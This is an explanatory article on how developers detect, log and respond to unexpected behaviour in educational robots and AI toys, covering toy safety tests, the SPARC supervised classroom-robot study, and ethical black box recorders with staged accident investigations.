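# Unexpected Behaviour in Trained Educational Robots: How Developers Detect, Log and Respond to It

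## What educational robots are and why they surprise their developers

An educational robot is a physical robot or talking toy sold or used to help someone learn. Some lead word games in preschools, and others are plush animals that answer children's questions at home. Engineers once scripted every line and movement. Many newer robots learn much of their behaviour from data, so their developers cannot list in advance everything the robots will do. An unexpected behaviour is an output or action that the developer did not intend or foresee.

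Unexpected behaviour is a broader category than failure. *Expect the Unexpected* (2021), a paper on how robots and the people around them cope with breakdowns, adopts an existing definition of failure as a degraded state in which a robot's behaviour departs from the ideal, normal or correct. An unexpected behaviour may fit that description, but it may also be harmless, or better than anything the developer had planned.

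### Social robots, talking toys and chat tutors

Social robots have a body, usually with a face or limbs, and interact through speech and gesture. NAO, a humanoid about 58 centimetres tall, is common in research. According to *Teachy Mini* (2026), a paper on a tutoring robot for universities, researchers have studied social robots as tutors, fellow learners and companions. For years a script or a hidden human operator supplied the robot's words. Developers now often connect the robot to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate replies. In *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025), Sievers connected the humanoid Pepper to ChatGPT and used it to teach new material to groups of high school students. Such robots are still rare in schools, and they can meet resistance. In July 2026, NPR's *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike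 AI robot teacher* reported that a district in Salamanca, New York, had paused its plan for a humanoid costing nearly $60,000 after state officials, teachers and residents raised concerns.

Talking toys are cheaper and far more common. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) describes the usual design as a Wi-Fi connection, a microphone, a language model that generates the reply, and a speaker. An older talking toy, Hello Barbie, which Mattel released in 2015, used speech recognition to pick from more than 8,000 prerecorded lines, according to *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026). An employee could have read every line before the doll went on sale, but nobody can read in advance everything a language model might say. Lawmakers have started to react, and a California law will pause sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1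 January 2027, according to CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*.

A chat tutor is a language model that helps someone learn through text or speech. It has no body, so it is not a robot, but it often runs on the same models as the robots and toys. The US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer advocacy group, tested four talking toys in 2025, and Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that three of them relied in part on a version of ChatGPT. A flaw in one model can therefore appear in both a homework helper and a teddy bear. Developers of chat tutors and general chatbots have published much fuller records of what went wrong than toy makers have.

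The model provider, the company that supplies the model, may know very little about the toy. In 2026 PIRG signed up as a developer with five providers. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build or whether it was for minors, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

### Two ways of training behaviour

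A robot can learn from a person's demonstrations. While the person operates the robot, the software records each action they choose and the situation in which they chose it. The situation is a list of measurements, such as the seconds since the child last moved a piece or the number of correct answers so far. Training turns these records into a policy, a rule the robot uses to choose an action *a* in a situation *s*, written *π(s) = a*. In one simple version, the software finds the recorded situation most similar to the current one, and the robot repeats the action the person chose then.

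That rule returns an action even when nothing in the store is really similar. It also compares only what the sensors measure. If a teacher kept the robot quiet because a child looked close to tears, and no sensor detects that, the data contain the silence but not the reason for it.

Language models are trained in two stages. The developer first splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model to give high probability to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. This produces fluent text, but not necessarily helpful text. In the second stage, people compare pairs of replies or another program grades them, and the developer uses the resulting score, called a reward signal, to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so if raters slightly prefer cheerful replies, the model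 can end up cheerful in conversations where cheerfulness is wrong.

Most toy companies do none of this training. They rent a finished model and steer it with a system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user speaks. Xiao and colleagues built ToyTalk, a browser program in which 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed talking versions of their own toys. The program put what each child typed about the toy's job, character, tone and rules into the system prompt. These settings did not fully determine the toy's behaviour, because a model can fill in traits that nobody specified or interpret an instruction in a way nobody intended.

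A guardrail is any instruction, filter or training measure meant to keep outputs within set limits. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment attributes many gaps in guardrails to training the models on adult internet content and adding child-safety layers afterwards.

### One question on its way through a toy

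Suppose a six-year-old asks a plush toy why tigers have stripes.

The microphone has to pick up only the question. Common Sense Media found toys that worked poorly with background noise, switched on in response to sounds that were not speech, or failed to detect a child talking to them. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* reports that one toy in PIRG's 2025 tests kept recording for 10 seconds after the user stopped speaking and another never stopped.

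Speech recognition turns the sound into text, often on another company's servers. Young children's speech is hard to transcribe. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (Sundstedt, Wingren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TalBot, a Furhat social robot that uses ChatGPT to play a guessing game with preschool children who have language difficulties. The clue described a striped animal, often orange and black. A child answered "tigel", which the recognition service transcribed as "dig". The model still told the child that the answer was almost correct and supplied the word "tiger", presumably because the clue was still in its input. That reply would baffle a reviewer who had only the transcript, though one who heard the audio would call it a success. The same leniency could also give credit to a child who really had said "dig".

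The toy's software then assembles the prompt. In ToyTalk, the prompt included the child's saved settings, classroom instructions, recent conversation and any relevant passages from uploaded reading material. If the earlier conversation is missing, the reply may ignore what the child said a moment ago. Some words may never reach the model because the software treats them as commands. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, gave three plush toys from the company Curio to eight children aged 6 to 11. "Go to sleep" ended a conversation but "go to bed" did not, so one boy complained that the toy had ignored him "like 26 million times".

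Next, the language model generates a reply, which can be fluent but wrong. Bondu told Common Sense Media's testers that iron is the most abundant element in the Milky Way with a two-digit atomic number, but the correct answer is neon. Miko 3 gave a worse answer when a tester posing as an eight-year-old asked for more places to jump from. Its list included the roof and a window.

A filter may check the reply before the child hears it, but filters can miss unsuitable replies or trigger when they shouldn't. Bondu explained "420", a slang term for cannabis, on an account set to age 6. In a BBC test, a toy bunny answered a question about what "sexual" means with a suicide-crisis message, according to NDTV's *AI Toy For Children Makes Chilling 'Killing You' Remark When Stress Tested*. A safety response triggered by mistake would explain this, but the cause is unknown because the BBC could not reach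 the maker.

Finally, the software turns the text into speech and, in a robot, into movement. TalBot's model adds labels to its text, such as for excitement or the next player's turn, and the robot converts them into a facial expression and a turn of the head. A wrong label would produce a wrong gesture even if the words were right. Toys also lag or freeze mid-sentence.

A developer can keep a log, a time-stamped record, of every step:

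| Step | What a log could record | A fault it would help to find |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Start and stop times, what triggered recording, the audio if parents and the law allow it | A television switched the toy on |
| Speech recognition | The transcript and the recogniser's confidence score | The child asked something else |
| Prompt | The full assembled text and the version of the system prompt | Earlier conversation dropped out |
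| Language model | Model version, settings and the unfiltered reply | The provider changed the model |
| Filter | The verdict, the rule behind it and any blocked text | A harmless reply set off a crisis message |
| Speech | The words and gestures delivered, the delay, any interruption | The child heard only half the answer |

ToyTalk's conversation log held 5,405 messages, each with its text, order, time and the toy's settings at that moment, which is enough to match an odd reply to the settings behind it. A log should also record what people did. For one lesson on AI mistakes, ToyTalk let instructors switch on deliberate factual errors. The software altered details in some replies before the child saw them, so that "three apples" could become "five apples". If the log didn't show that an instructor had switched this on, a reviewer would count the errors as the model's own.

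The transcript in a parent's app differs from a developer's log. Common Sense Media found words missing from the parents' transcript, with no explanation.

### Why testing does not catch everything

Even when all six steps work as designed, replies vary. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens, and the software usually picks among them partly by chance. Chatbot toys "won't typically respond the same way twice", according to PIRG, quoted in Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Short tests can therefore miss rare bad replies. If a question draws a bad reply once in 1,000 times, a tester who asks it 20 times has about a 2% chance of seeing that reply. If 10,000 children each ask it once, about ten of them will hear it. The developer also cannot count on reproducing the reply afterwards, which is a good reason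 to store the output itself.

Users also put robots in situations that the training data and tests didn't cover. *Expect the Unexpected* argues that better design will never remove this problem for robots that work among people whose goals and abilities change. Children add to the problem by testing robots on purpose. Xiao and colleagues classed about three in five of the children's messages to their toys as attempts to find out what the toy knew, who it was or what it could do. One boy in the Curio study asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5" and cheered when the toy had no answer.

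Long conversations are a separate weakness. Two of the seven toys PIRG tested for its 2026 report, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous household items, and their safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A developer who tests only single questions would not see this decline. It likely happens because the system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so the instructions become a smaller share of the text that shapes each reply.

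The model usually runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can update or retire it without any change to the toy or its system prompt. Earlier test results then no longer apply to the current product. The provider can also cut off a company's access, as OpenAI did to the maker of the Kumma teddy bear in November 2025.

### Detect, log, review, decide, respond

Handling an unexpected behaviour takes five steps, whether it occurs in a single classroom robot or a chatbot with millions of users. First, a person or an automated system detects the behaviour. A log records what happened, if logging was already running. A person then reviews the log. Finally, the developer decides whether the behaviour was good, harmless or bad, and responds.

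Detection is less reliable than it looks. *Expect the Unexpected* presents a hypothetical robot that automatically alerts an engineer to a problem, but also one whose diagnostic program misses a failed sensor. With toys, a child is usually the first to see a problem. Children in the ToyTalk study noticed mismatches and typically corrected the toy, kept going or tested it again, but few went back to change its settings. Parents are often unsure whether anything went wrong. In a Common Sense Media poll of parents whose children used AI toys, 33% were unsure whether the toy had said something inappropriate, and 4% reported that it had. The organisation's own testers judged 27% of the replies in their assessment unsuitable for children, but this figure is not comparable with the poll results because the testers were looking for problems and counted replies rather than families.

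A person can review a robot's output before or after it reaches the learner. In review before delivery, the person approves, edits or blocks the output. An automatic filter does not count as review because no person looks at the output. In review after delivery, the person examines logs or reports once the learner has heard the reply or seen the action. Review before delivery can prevent harm, but someone must check every output. A teacher beside one robot may be able to do this, but a company with thousands of toys in bedrooms cannot. Review after delivery takes much less attention and can reveal patterns across many conversations, though it comes too late to protect the child in the conversation under review.

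Developers can respond to unexpected behaviour by adding a line to the system prompt, tightening a filter, training the model further, switching to a different model or withdrawing the robot from sale. They may also decide to keep a behaviour that turned out well. Because replies vary by chance, developers have to repeat the original question many times, including in long conversations, before concluding that a change worked.

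## A classroom robot whose teacher could stop each action

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019), Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested a method that let a person review a robot's actions before it carried them out. A NAO robot helped children at two primary schools in Plymouth, England, play a game about food webs. A woman with a tablet taught the robot during the sessions and could stop any action it proposed. The team called the method Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies (SPARC).

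This was an early result. The robot had no language model and chose from a fixed list of actions. The team had previously tested SPARC only in simulation and with a second robot standing in for a person. They wanted a person in charge because a robot that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and a child who loses trust in a robot may not regain it.

### How the robot learned from the teacher

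The game shows ten animals on a large touchscreen between the child and the robot. Each animal loses energy until the child drags it to something it eats, and a round ends when three animals have run out of energy. The robot can move an animal towards its food as a hint, point something out, repeat the rules, or offer praise or encouragement.

The robot starts with no policy. The teacher sits out of the child's view, watches a copy of the game on her tablet and taps the actions she wants the robot to perform. The software learns from these demonstrations and soon begins to propose actions on the tablet. She can confirm a proposal, cancel it or pick another action. If she does nothing, the robot performs the proposed action after a short delay. Senft and colleagues chose this default to save her effort, since a robot that had learned well would need few corrections.

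The software describes each situation with 210 numbers between 0 and 1, such as each animal's energy, the distances between items and how recently the child touched something. It can choose among 655 actions. Most of the 210 numbers are irrelevant to any one action (the eagle's energy hardly matters when the mouse needs wheat), and if the software compared all of them, the irrelevant ones would outweigh the few that matter. So when the teacher chose an action, she also marked on the tablet what it depended on, and the software ignored the rest. Each example is stored as *(a, s′, r)*, where *a* is the action, *s′* is the shortened description of the situation, and *r* is a reward of 1 for an acceptable action or −1 for one she refused.

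Twice a second, the software compares the current situation with every stored example, using only the numbers kept in that example. It finds the closest example for each action, estimates the reward that action would earn now, and decides whether the best action is good enough to propose. The threshold for proposing an action changes as the teacher responds.

Suppose the teacher once moved the mouse towards the wheat when the mouse's energy was 0.2, and marked the mouse and the wheat as relevant. If the mouse's energy later drops to 0.25 at a similar distance from the wheat, the old example is a close match and the robot proposes the same hint, wherever the eagle is. If she had refused the hint the first time, the match would carry a −1 and count against proposing it again.

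The algorithm does not track time directly, but some of the 210 numbers jump when an event occurs and then decay exponentially. For example, one of these numbers is higher two seconds after a child feeds an animal than ten seconds after. By matching these values, the robot also learns when the teacher tends to act.

A robot built this way repeats actions the teacher has already used, so it can't give a child a list of places to jump from. Its unexpected behaviour is mostly taking familiar actions at the wrong moment, or taking too many of them.

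### One minute with the 23rd child

Senft and colleagues printed a log of the first minute of play with the 23rd of the 25 children whom the teacher supervised, when training was nearly over. The robot made eight proposals in that minute:

| Time (seconds) | Robot's proposal | What the child was doing | Teacher's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | Congratulate | Had fed a fly to the frog | Chose "wait" after 1.0 s |
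| 14.6 | Encourage | Had fed an apple to the fly | Confirmed after 2.3 s |
| 20.6 | Congratulate | Had fed a bird to the snake, then tried wheat | Moved the dragonfly near the fly instead, after 2.8 s |
| 30.7 | Encourage | Kept offering the dragonfly an apple, which it does not eat | Chose "wait" after 1.1 s |
| 34.7 | Repeat the rules | Had just picked up the wolf | Chose "wait" after 1.3 s |
| 38.3 | Congratulate | Had just picked up the grasshopper | Moved the mouse near the wheat instead, after 6.1 s |
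| 51.4 | Congratulate | Had fed wheat to the mouse twice | Confirmed after 0.9 s |
| 54.4 | Congratulate | Was feeding the mouse more wheat | Chose "wait" after 1.7 s |

The teacher confirmed two of the robot's eight proposals. She refused some of the others because of their timing rather than their content. She put off the first congratulation, then gave one herself at 9.1 seconds, just after the child had also fed the fly. She and the robot agreed on the action and differed by two and a half seconds on when to do it, but a simple count would record one rejected proposal and one action of her own. The proposal to repeat the rules was out of date 0.3 seconds later, when the child fed a mouse to the wolf.

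The log also records the child's next moves, so a reader can check whether the teacher's own choices worked. Her second hint worked. The robot finished moving the mouse towards the wheat at 48.9 seconds, and the child fed the mouse wheat at 50.3 seconds. Senft and colleagues give this as an example of the robot helping a child find a new connection. The teacher's earlier hint, which put the dragonfly next to the fly, didn't work. During the rest of the minute, the child offered the dragonfly an apple eight times and never tried the fly.

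Though detailed, the log has gaps that would matter in an investigation. It does not record the teacher's reasons, so "wait" could mean that a proposal was wrong, too early or one too many. The sixth proposal was pending for about six seconds before the teacher chose a different action. The main table describes her choice as made "instead", which implies that the robot never spoke the proposed congratulation, but the log has no entries for the robot's speech to confirm this. A second copy of the log, in the paper's supplement, shows an unexplained "reset" during those six seconds that the main table omits. The second copy also uses "selects" both for proposals she confirmed and for actions she chose herself.

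### What the robot learned and what the children gained

The study included 75 children aged 8 to 10, with 25 in each of three conditions. One group had a passive robot that gave instructions before the game and no help during it. Another had the supervised robot, which learned throughout, so the 25th child met a better-trained robot than the first. The last group had an autonomous robot that used the finished policy without a teacher. Every child played four rounds and took a test of food-web knowledge before, halfway through and after the game.

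The team compared the conditions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. The team treated values above 3 as strong evidence of a difference and values below one third as evidence of no difference.

The autonomous robot reproduced the teacher's timing. For all five types of action that the robots used often enough to compare, the gap between a child's last successful feeding and the robot's action was similar whether or not she was supervising, with Bayes factors between 0.13 and 0.21. But the autonomous robot used four of the five types at clearly different rates than she did, with Bayes factors from about 22 for hints to about 51,000 for encouragement. The team thinks this is probably because some stored examples match new situations far more often than others, so the robot keeps returning to them. The reported statistics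 imply that the autonomous robot took about 1,390 of these actions, 14% more than the roughly 1,216 taken by the supervised robot.

A supervisor judging one action at a time could easily miss this kind of drift. Each word of encouragement may come at a sensible moment, while how often the robot encourages students slowly moves away from what the teacher would have chosen. Someone has to count actions over many sessions to see the drift.

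Children explored more of the game with either active robot than with the passive one, finding more distinct correct pairings of animal and food per round (Bayes factors of 512 for the supervised robot and 246 for the autonomous robot). The two active robots did not differ on this measure. The evidence that the active robots helped children keep the animals alive longer was weaker. Children did better with the supervised robot than with the passive one, but the autonomous robot's advantage fell just short of the team's threshold, and the overall test was inconclusive.

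None of this produced more measurable learning. The team scored each test so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect answer earned 1, then calculated what share of the missing knowledge each child had gained:

*g* = (*P*_final − *P*_initial) / (*P*_max − *P*_initial)

The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised robot and 0.14 with the autonomous one. The Bayes factor of 0.15 favours no difference. A child who first drew five correct links and three wrong ones would score about 0.17, and a gain of 0.12 would raise that to about 0.27. The children learned something from the game, but the robot's help didn't add to it.

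Even the extra exploration is hard to attribute to what the robot had learned, because the study compared the learned behaviour only with no behaviour. Senft and colleagues concede that a hand-designed policy, or one that picked actions at random, might have done as well. An active robot may prompt a child to try more things, whatever the robot does. *LEADOR* (2021), a guide by members of the same team to designing social robots with the people who will use them, describes a follow-up that addressed this limitation by including a robot with hand-designed behaviour in the comparison. In that study, a fitness instructor taught the robot.

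### Why the teacher kept refusing good proposals

The team expected the teacher to have less work as the robot improved, because she would accept more proposals, refuse fewer and choose fewer actions herself. None of these three numbers changed reliably over the 25 children. A straight-line trend explained 2% of the variation in acceptances, 9% in refusals and 0.1% in her own choices.

The teacher's diary complicates two possible explanations for those numbers: that the robot had stopped improving, and that she never came to trust it. In the first few sessions she concentrated on making the robot behave properly and paid little attention to its proposals. By the third she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions", and she knew that she was dismissing more than she wanted to. In session 4 she found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about session 12 she wrote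 of letting it carry out many of its proposals, and in session 13 she noticed that it "was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them". Later, she found the robot really easy to control but tended to refuse its proposals "even when they are valid".

The teacher's opinion of the robot rose while her behaviour towards it stayed much the same. Senft and colleagues attribute this to the number of proposals, which sometimes left her too little time to judge each one properly. The logged minute fits that explanation, as proposals arrived about every seven seconds and she typically answered within a second or two while also following the child's game. The 25 supervised children played for a little over three hours in total, an average of seven to eight minutes each. At the logged minute's pace, she would have had to judge about 60 proposals per child.

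The refusals may also have slowed the robot's learning. The software stored each refusal as a −1, meaning that the action was wrong. If the teacher cancelled a well-timed hint out of habit or haste, the −1 would discourage the robot from offering it the next time, and the log would record the mistake as expert feedback. Nobody went back to separate the careless refusals from the considered ones, so it is unclear how much this contributed.

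The diary is limited evidence because it comes from one person, a psychology PhD student at the same university who later became one of the paper's authors. Another teacher might have accepted more of the robot's actions, or cancelled all of them until the end. The boundaries between her phases are also approximate. But she did not know the team's hypotheses or how the algorithm worked, which makes it less likely that she wrote what the team hoped to read.

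She also reported that her workload fell, although the number of taps did not. Practice can make the same number of decisions less tiring. In support of her account, the team observed that she began typing notes on a laptop while looking at the robot's controls. That is also a sign of divided attention, which matters because her job was to catch bad actions within seconds.

### When no answer counts as approval

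Divided attention matters more in SPARC than it would in a system that waits for permission, because the robot carries out any proposal the teacher doesn't answer. She may have judged it acceptable, or she may have been watching the child, typing a note or still thinking about the previous proposal.

The delay before each action guaranteed the teacher a chance to vet it, but the robot went ahead if she did not respond. Senft and colleagues nonetheless write that she vetted each action before the robot performed it. Their results divide proposals into accepted and refused, with no separate count of those that ran because she did not respond, so the published figures don't show how many actions she actually approved. The algorithm's flowchart has the same two outcomes, so an unanswered proposal appears to enter the robot's memory with a reward of 1, as though she had approved it, which makes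 similar proposals more likely.

Under this rule, it makes sense that the teacher cancelled every action in session 3. When proposals come too quickly to judge and each one goes ahead unless she cancels it, cancelling everything is the only safe habit. This protects the child from bad actions, but it also blocks good ones and fills the training data with refusals made without considering the action.

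The autonomous condition gives some idea of what would happen if a teacher paid no attention. The team replaced the teacher's tablet with a program that accepted every proposal after the short delay, and *LEADOR* adds that they switched off the robot's learning. The children explored as much as those with the real teacher and learned no less. Approving actions by default seems a reasonable trade-off for this game, where the robot was already trained and could do nothing worse than give a badly timed hint. The result is weak evidence about the first few sessions, when the robot had hardly any examples to draw on, and no evidence about a robot that composes its own sentences.

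The opposite default, in which the robot acts only if the teacher approves, also has a drawback. If the teacher turns to help another pupil, the robot does nothing and the child misses a hint that was useful for only a few seconds. Waiting for approval is easier when human tutors check typed chat messages, because a pupil can tolerate a pause before a written reply. A classroom robot could combine the two rules, giving praise unless the teacher stops it but waiting for a tap before it moves anything on the child's screen. Senft and colleagues suggest letting the teacher adjust the learning algorithm's settings, which could include how readily it makes proposals. Whichever rule developers pick, they should label actions that ran without a response differently in the log from those a person confirmed. This would take one extra label, and it would have shown whether the teacher reviewed actions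 more or less closely as the teacher's trust grew.

### Supervision after language models

Language models have made the supervisor's job harder, because a new sentence takes longer to judge than a button marked "encourage". *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that combine robots with language models, reports that in some studies an experimenter still approves the model's replies before the robot speaks them. In others, a person corrects the robot while it is running or selects which generated material it uses. The review describes such shared control as a practical defence against inappropriate replies, conversations that break down and physical danger.

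*Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026), which cites SPARC, examines how the choice of interface for a robot's human operator shapes the conversation. The diary suggests why this deserves study. The teacher had the authority to stop every action, but she was worn down by how often the tablet prompted her to use it.

Some recent tutoring robots rely on limits that the developer sets in advance. In the TalBot guessing game, the language model itself steers the conversation back when a child goes off topic. Sundstedt and colleagues tested and revised their first prototype with 13 preschool children and 7 educators, whom they interviewed about the robot's performance. Those educators could influence the next version, which is different from being able to stop a sentence before a child hears it.

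*Teachy Mini* used a system prompt, passages retrieved from course material and software that adjusted the prompt during the session. Its 24 participants rated the robot as a more responsible tutor than a control robot without these measures. This is a better comparison than SPARC's with a passive robot, because both *Teachy Mini* robots taught.

*Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) describes another approach, in which children act as the teacher and train a classroom robot in real time by giving feedback on its performance. The robot plays the role of a fellow learner who improves as they go. Its wrong answers can be useful because correcting them gives children practice, but children can only correct mistakes they recognise.

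In interviews for *SET-PAiREd* (2025), a study of an AI-assisted learning robot for young children, six parents stressed that they should be able to review and verify what the AI produces. One asked where the content came from and whether it was safe. A parent who reviews a lesson the evening before has minutes to judge it, rather than the seconds SPARC's teacher had for each action.

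## A flight recorder for social robots

SPARC's log existed because Senft and colleagues wrote the robot's software themselves, for one study. A school that buys a robot can't count on it keeping a similar log. If the robot hurts a pupil or starts behaving strangely, the school may have to rely on whatever the manufacturer chooses to disclose.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist in Oxford, proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They developed the idea in RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project that began in 2019. The black box is a software or hardware module that records what a robot senses, what it decides and what it tells its motors to do. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. Winfield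 and Jirotka call it ethical because they think deploying a social robot without one would be irresponsible, not because it judges whether the robot's actions are ethical.

### What the draft standard covers

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard that is free for anyone to use. The draft defines three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a person responsible for the robot. A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the times of the oldest and newest. "Robot data" records hold everything else. Each record has a date, a time and a checksum, a short code computed from the record's contents that helps to show whether they have changed.

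Every item in a record has a four-character label. The position the software commands a motor to reach is *actD*, and the position the motor reaches is *actV*, so a difference between the two can reveal a jam. A command to the robot, typed or transcribed from speech, is *txtC*, and the robot's reply is *txtR*. Sound clips go into *micI* and camera stills into *camF*. The field *decC* holds a numeric code for the robot's decision and, if the developer chooses, a reason. Other fields cover touch, distance, acceleration, battery level and Wi-Fi, and manufacturers can define up to 99 more under the label *sysX*.

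Nearly all of these fields are optional. Besides the items that identify, date and check a record, the only required field is the time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the draft without recording any decisions, sound or movement. Some flexibility makes sense, since a plush toy has no wheels to log, but any robot that chooses its own actions could record a decision code.

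The draft suggests recording data from the motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and irregular events such as spoken commands when they happen. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. How far back the log goes depends mainly on the images. Each image in the draft's example takes up 307,200 bytes, and storing it as hexadecimal text, as the draft specifies, doubles that. One image every ten seconds comes to about 5.3 gigabytes a day, so a 32-gigabyte card would hold six days. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours and some car recorders only 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2021). That is enough for a crash, which people notice immediately, but parents may take weeks to notice that a toy has been upsetting their child.

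The draft has no rules on who may read the log. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, called it incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. The draft also offers little protection against tampering. Its non-cryptographic checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately edited a record could compute a new checksum to match. This matters when a manufacturer holds the only copy of the evidence about its own product.

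The following invented log uses the draft's fields for Pip, an imaginary toy robot that dances on request. It leaves out dates, record sizes, checksums and the robot's own clock.

| Record | Time | Fields | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data | 16:00:00:000 | botN Pip; botM Example Toys; resP J. Smith, telephone number; ebbN PipLog v1 | Which robot this is and whom to call |
| Robot data 1 | 16:02:08:000 | actD 001:+0010.00; actV 001:+0010.00; tchS 01:000 | The right arm is at 10 degrees, as demanded, and nothing is touching it |
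| Robot data 2 | 16:02:09:300 | txtC top; micI 01, sound clip | Speech recognition returned the word "top" |
| Robot data 3 | 16:02:09:400 | decC 0031:user asked for top | The software chose the spinning-top dance |
| Robot data 4 | 16:02:09:500 | txtR Let's spin! | The robot spoke |
| Robot data 5 | 16:02:10:000 | actD 001:+0090.00; actV 001:+0034.00; tchS 01:640 | The arm should be at 90 degrees but is at 34, with pressure on the touch sensor |
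| Robot data 6 | 16:02:12:000 | actD 001:+0090.00; actV 001:+0034.00; tchS 01:655 | The arm has not moved for two seconds and is still pushing |

The fifth record could show an arm still rising, but the sixth shows that something is blocking it. The decision field lists the dance as the user's request, but an investigator who played the sound clip would hear the child say "stop". The clip is optional, and without it an investigator relying on the log would blame the child. The developer could make the robot treat "top" as "stop" while it is moving, and cut power to any arm that meets resistance.

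Timestamps also need checking. In the draft's own example, the commands "Run" and "Halt" have the same timestamp, although the position of "Run" in the log puts it more than ten seconds after "Halt". Anyone who sorted those records by time would see both commands arrive at once.

### Versions for the e-puck and MiRo

Winfield wrote an early version for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, and described it in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). It was designed to log two motor values, eight infrared distance readings, the battery level and a decision code. For example, code 2 might mean "turn left" and be followed by an angle of 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right". To use the recorder on another robot, a developer would have to rewrite only the list of data and the function that fetches them.

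A sample record in the draft standard, for a similar wheeled robot, shows why it helps to store the reason for an action next to the sensor readings. The recorded reason for a left turn is an obstacle on the robot's right. Two of the robot's eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15, while the others all read 0.05, so an investigator can see that something was probably there.

Winfield expected the e-puck to send its data to the recorder over Wi-Fi. This is convenient in a laboratory, but the recorder stops receiving data if the link fails, and that may be the moment an investigator needs to examine.

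The team also built and tested a recorder for MiRo, a robot shaped like a small animal, but Winfield gives no test results. By June 2024 the project had built several recorders and a tool to display their logs, according to the programme for a RoboTIPS event (RoboTIPS, 2024).

### Staged accidents

Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that the recorder works as a safety measure only within an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts. RoboTIPS took its investigation procedure from aviation and healthcare, where investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. To work out why an incident happened, the project adopted why-because analysis. Investigators list the relevant events, including things that should have happened but didn't, and test each suspected cause by asking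 whether the outcome would have occurred without it.

Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional case in *Robot Accident Investigation*. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and the home robot that should raise the alarm does not. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. A paramedic saw the robot wandering, apparently aimlessly. The cleaner mentions wiping the whole robot with disinfectant every week. The log shows faulty data from the camera and other sensors. It also shows that the robot repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that linked it to sensors around the flat, and that it asked aloud for help with the connection several times.

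The investigators needed both the witnesses and the log. The log shows that the sensors were failing, but only the cleaner's account suggests why. Rose can explain her fall, which the log didn't record. The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to report it. They recommend adding a backup connection, no longer using the disinfectant, and sending alerts to an engineer instead of to Rose, who probably hadn't understood the robot's requests.

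The researchers invented the accident, the testimony and the log together, so it's not surprising that the three were consistent. In April 2022 they acted out a version of the scenario with people who mostly didn't know the full story. Five colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the resident (now called Ross), a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and a manager, alongside a Pepper robot. Only the man playing Ross knew the full scenario, so the others came upon the accident much as real witnesses would. Two volunteer investigators then inspected the scene, interviewed all five and read the log. According to Winfield, they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident even though the testimony was not always reliable. He did not publish their detailed findings because the team planned to repeat the accident with new volunteers. The team did this in July, and the new investigators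 also identified the robot's role correctly, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

The next case, in June 2023, involved a young girl whose attachment to her toy robot dog became addictive and stressful for several reasons, including a software virus that changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged the investigation but not the harm to the girl. The investigators used testimony and the log to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour, but RoboTIPS does not say which log entries revealed the virus. The draft standard has no field for detecting altered software. Investigators could compare the dog's decisions before and after the change, provided the recorder had not yet overwritten the earlier ones. Its memory holds only days of data, so it is poorly suited to investigating harm that builds up over months.

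The team published much fuller findings for its last case, staged in February 2024, in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears, in this case to lift boxes in a warehouse. The wearer, Paul, gets into a scuffle with a co-worker, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul goes back to work unsupervised, against his manager's advice, and a box drops onto his face. He later says the exoskeleton had stopped responding, but his manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

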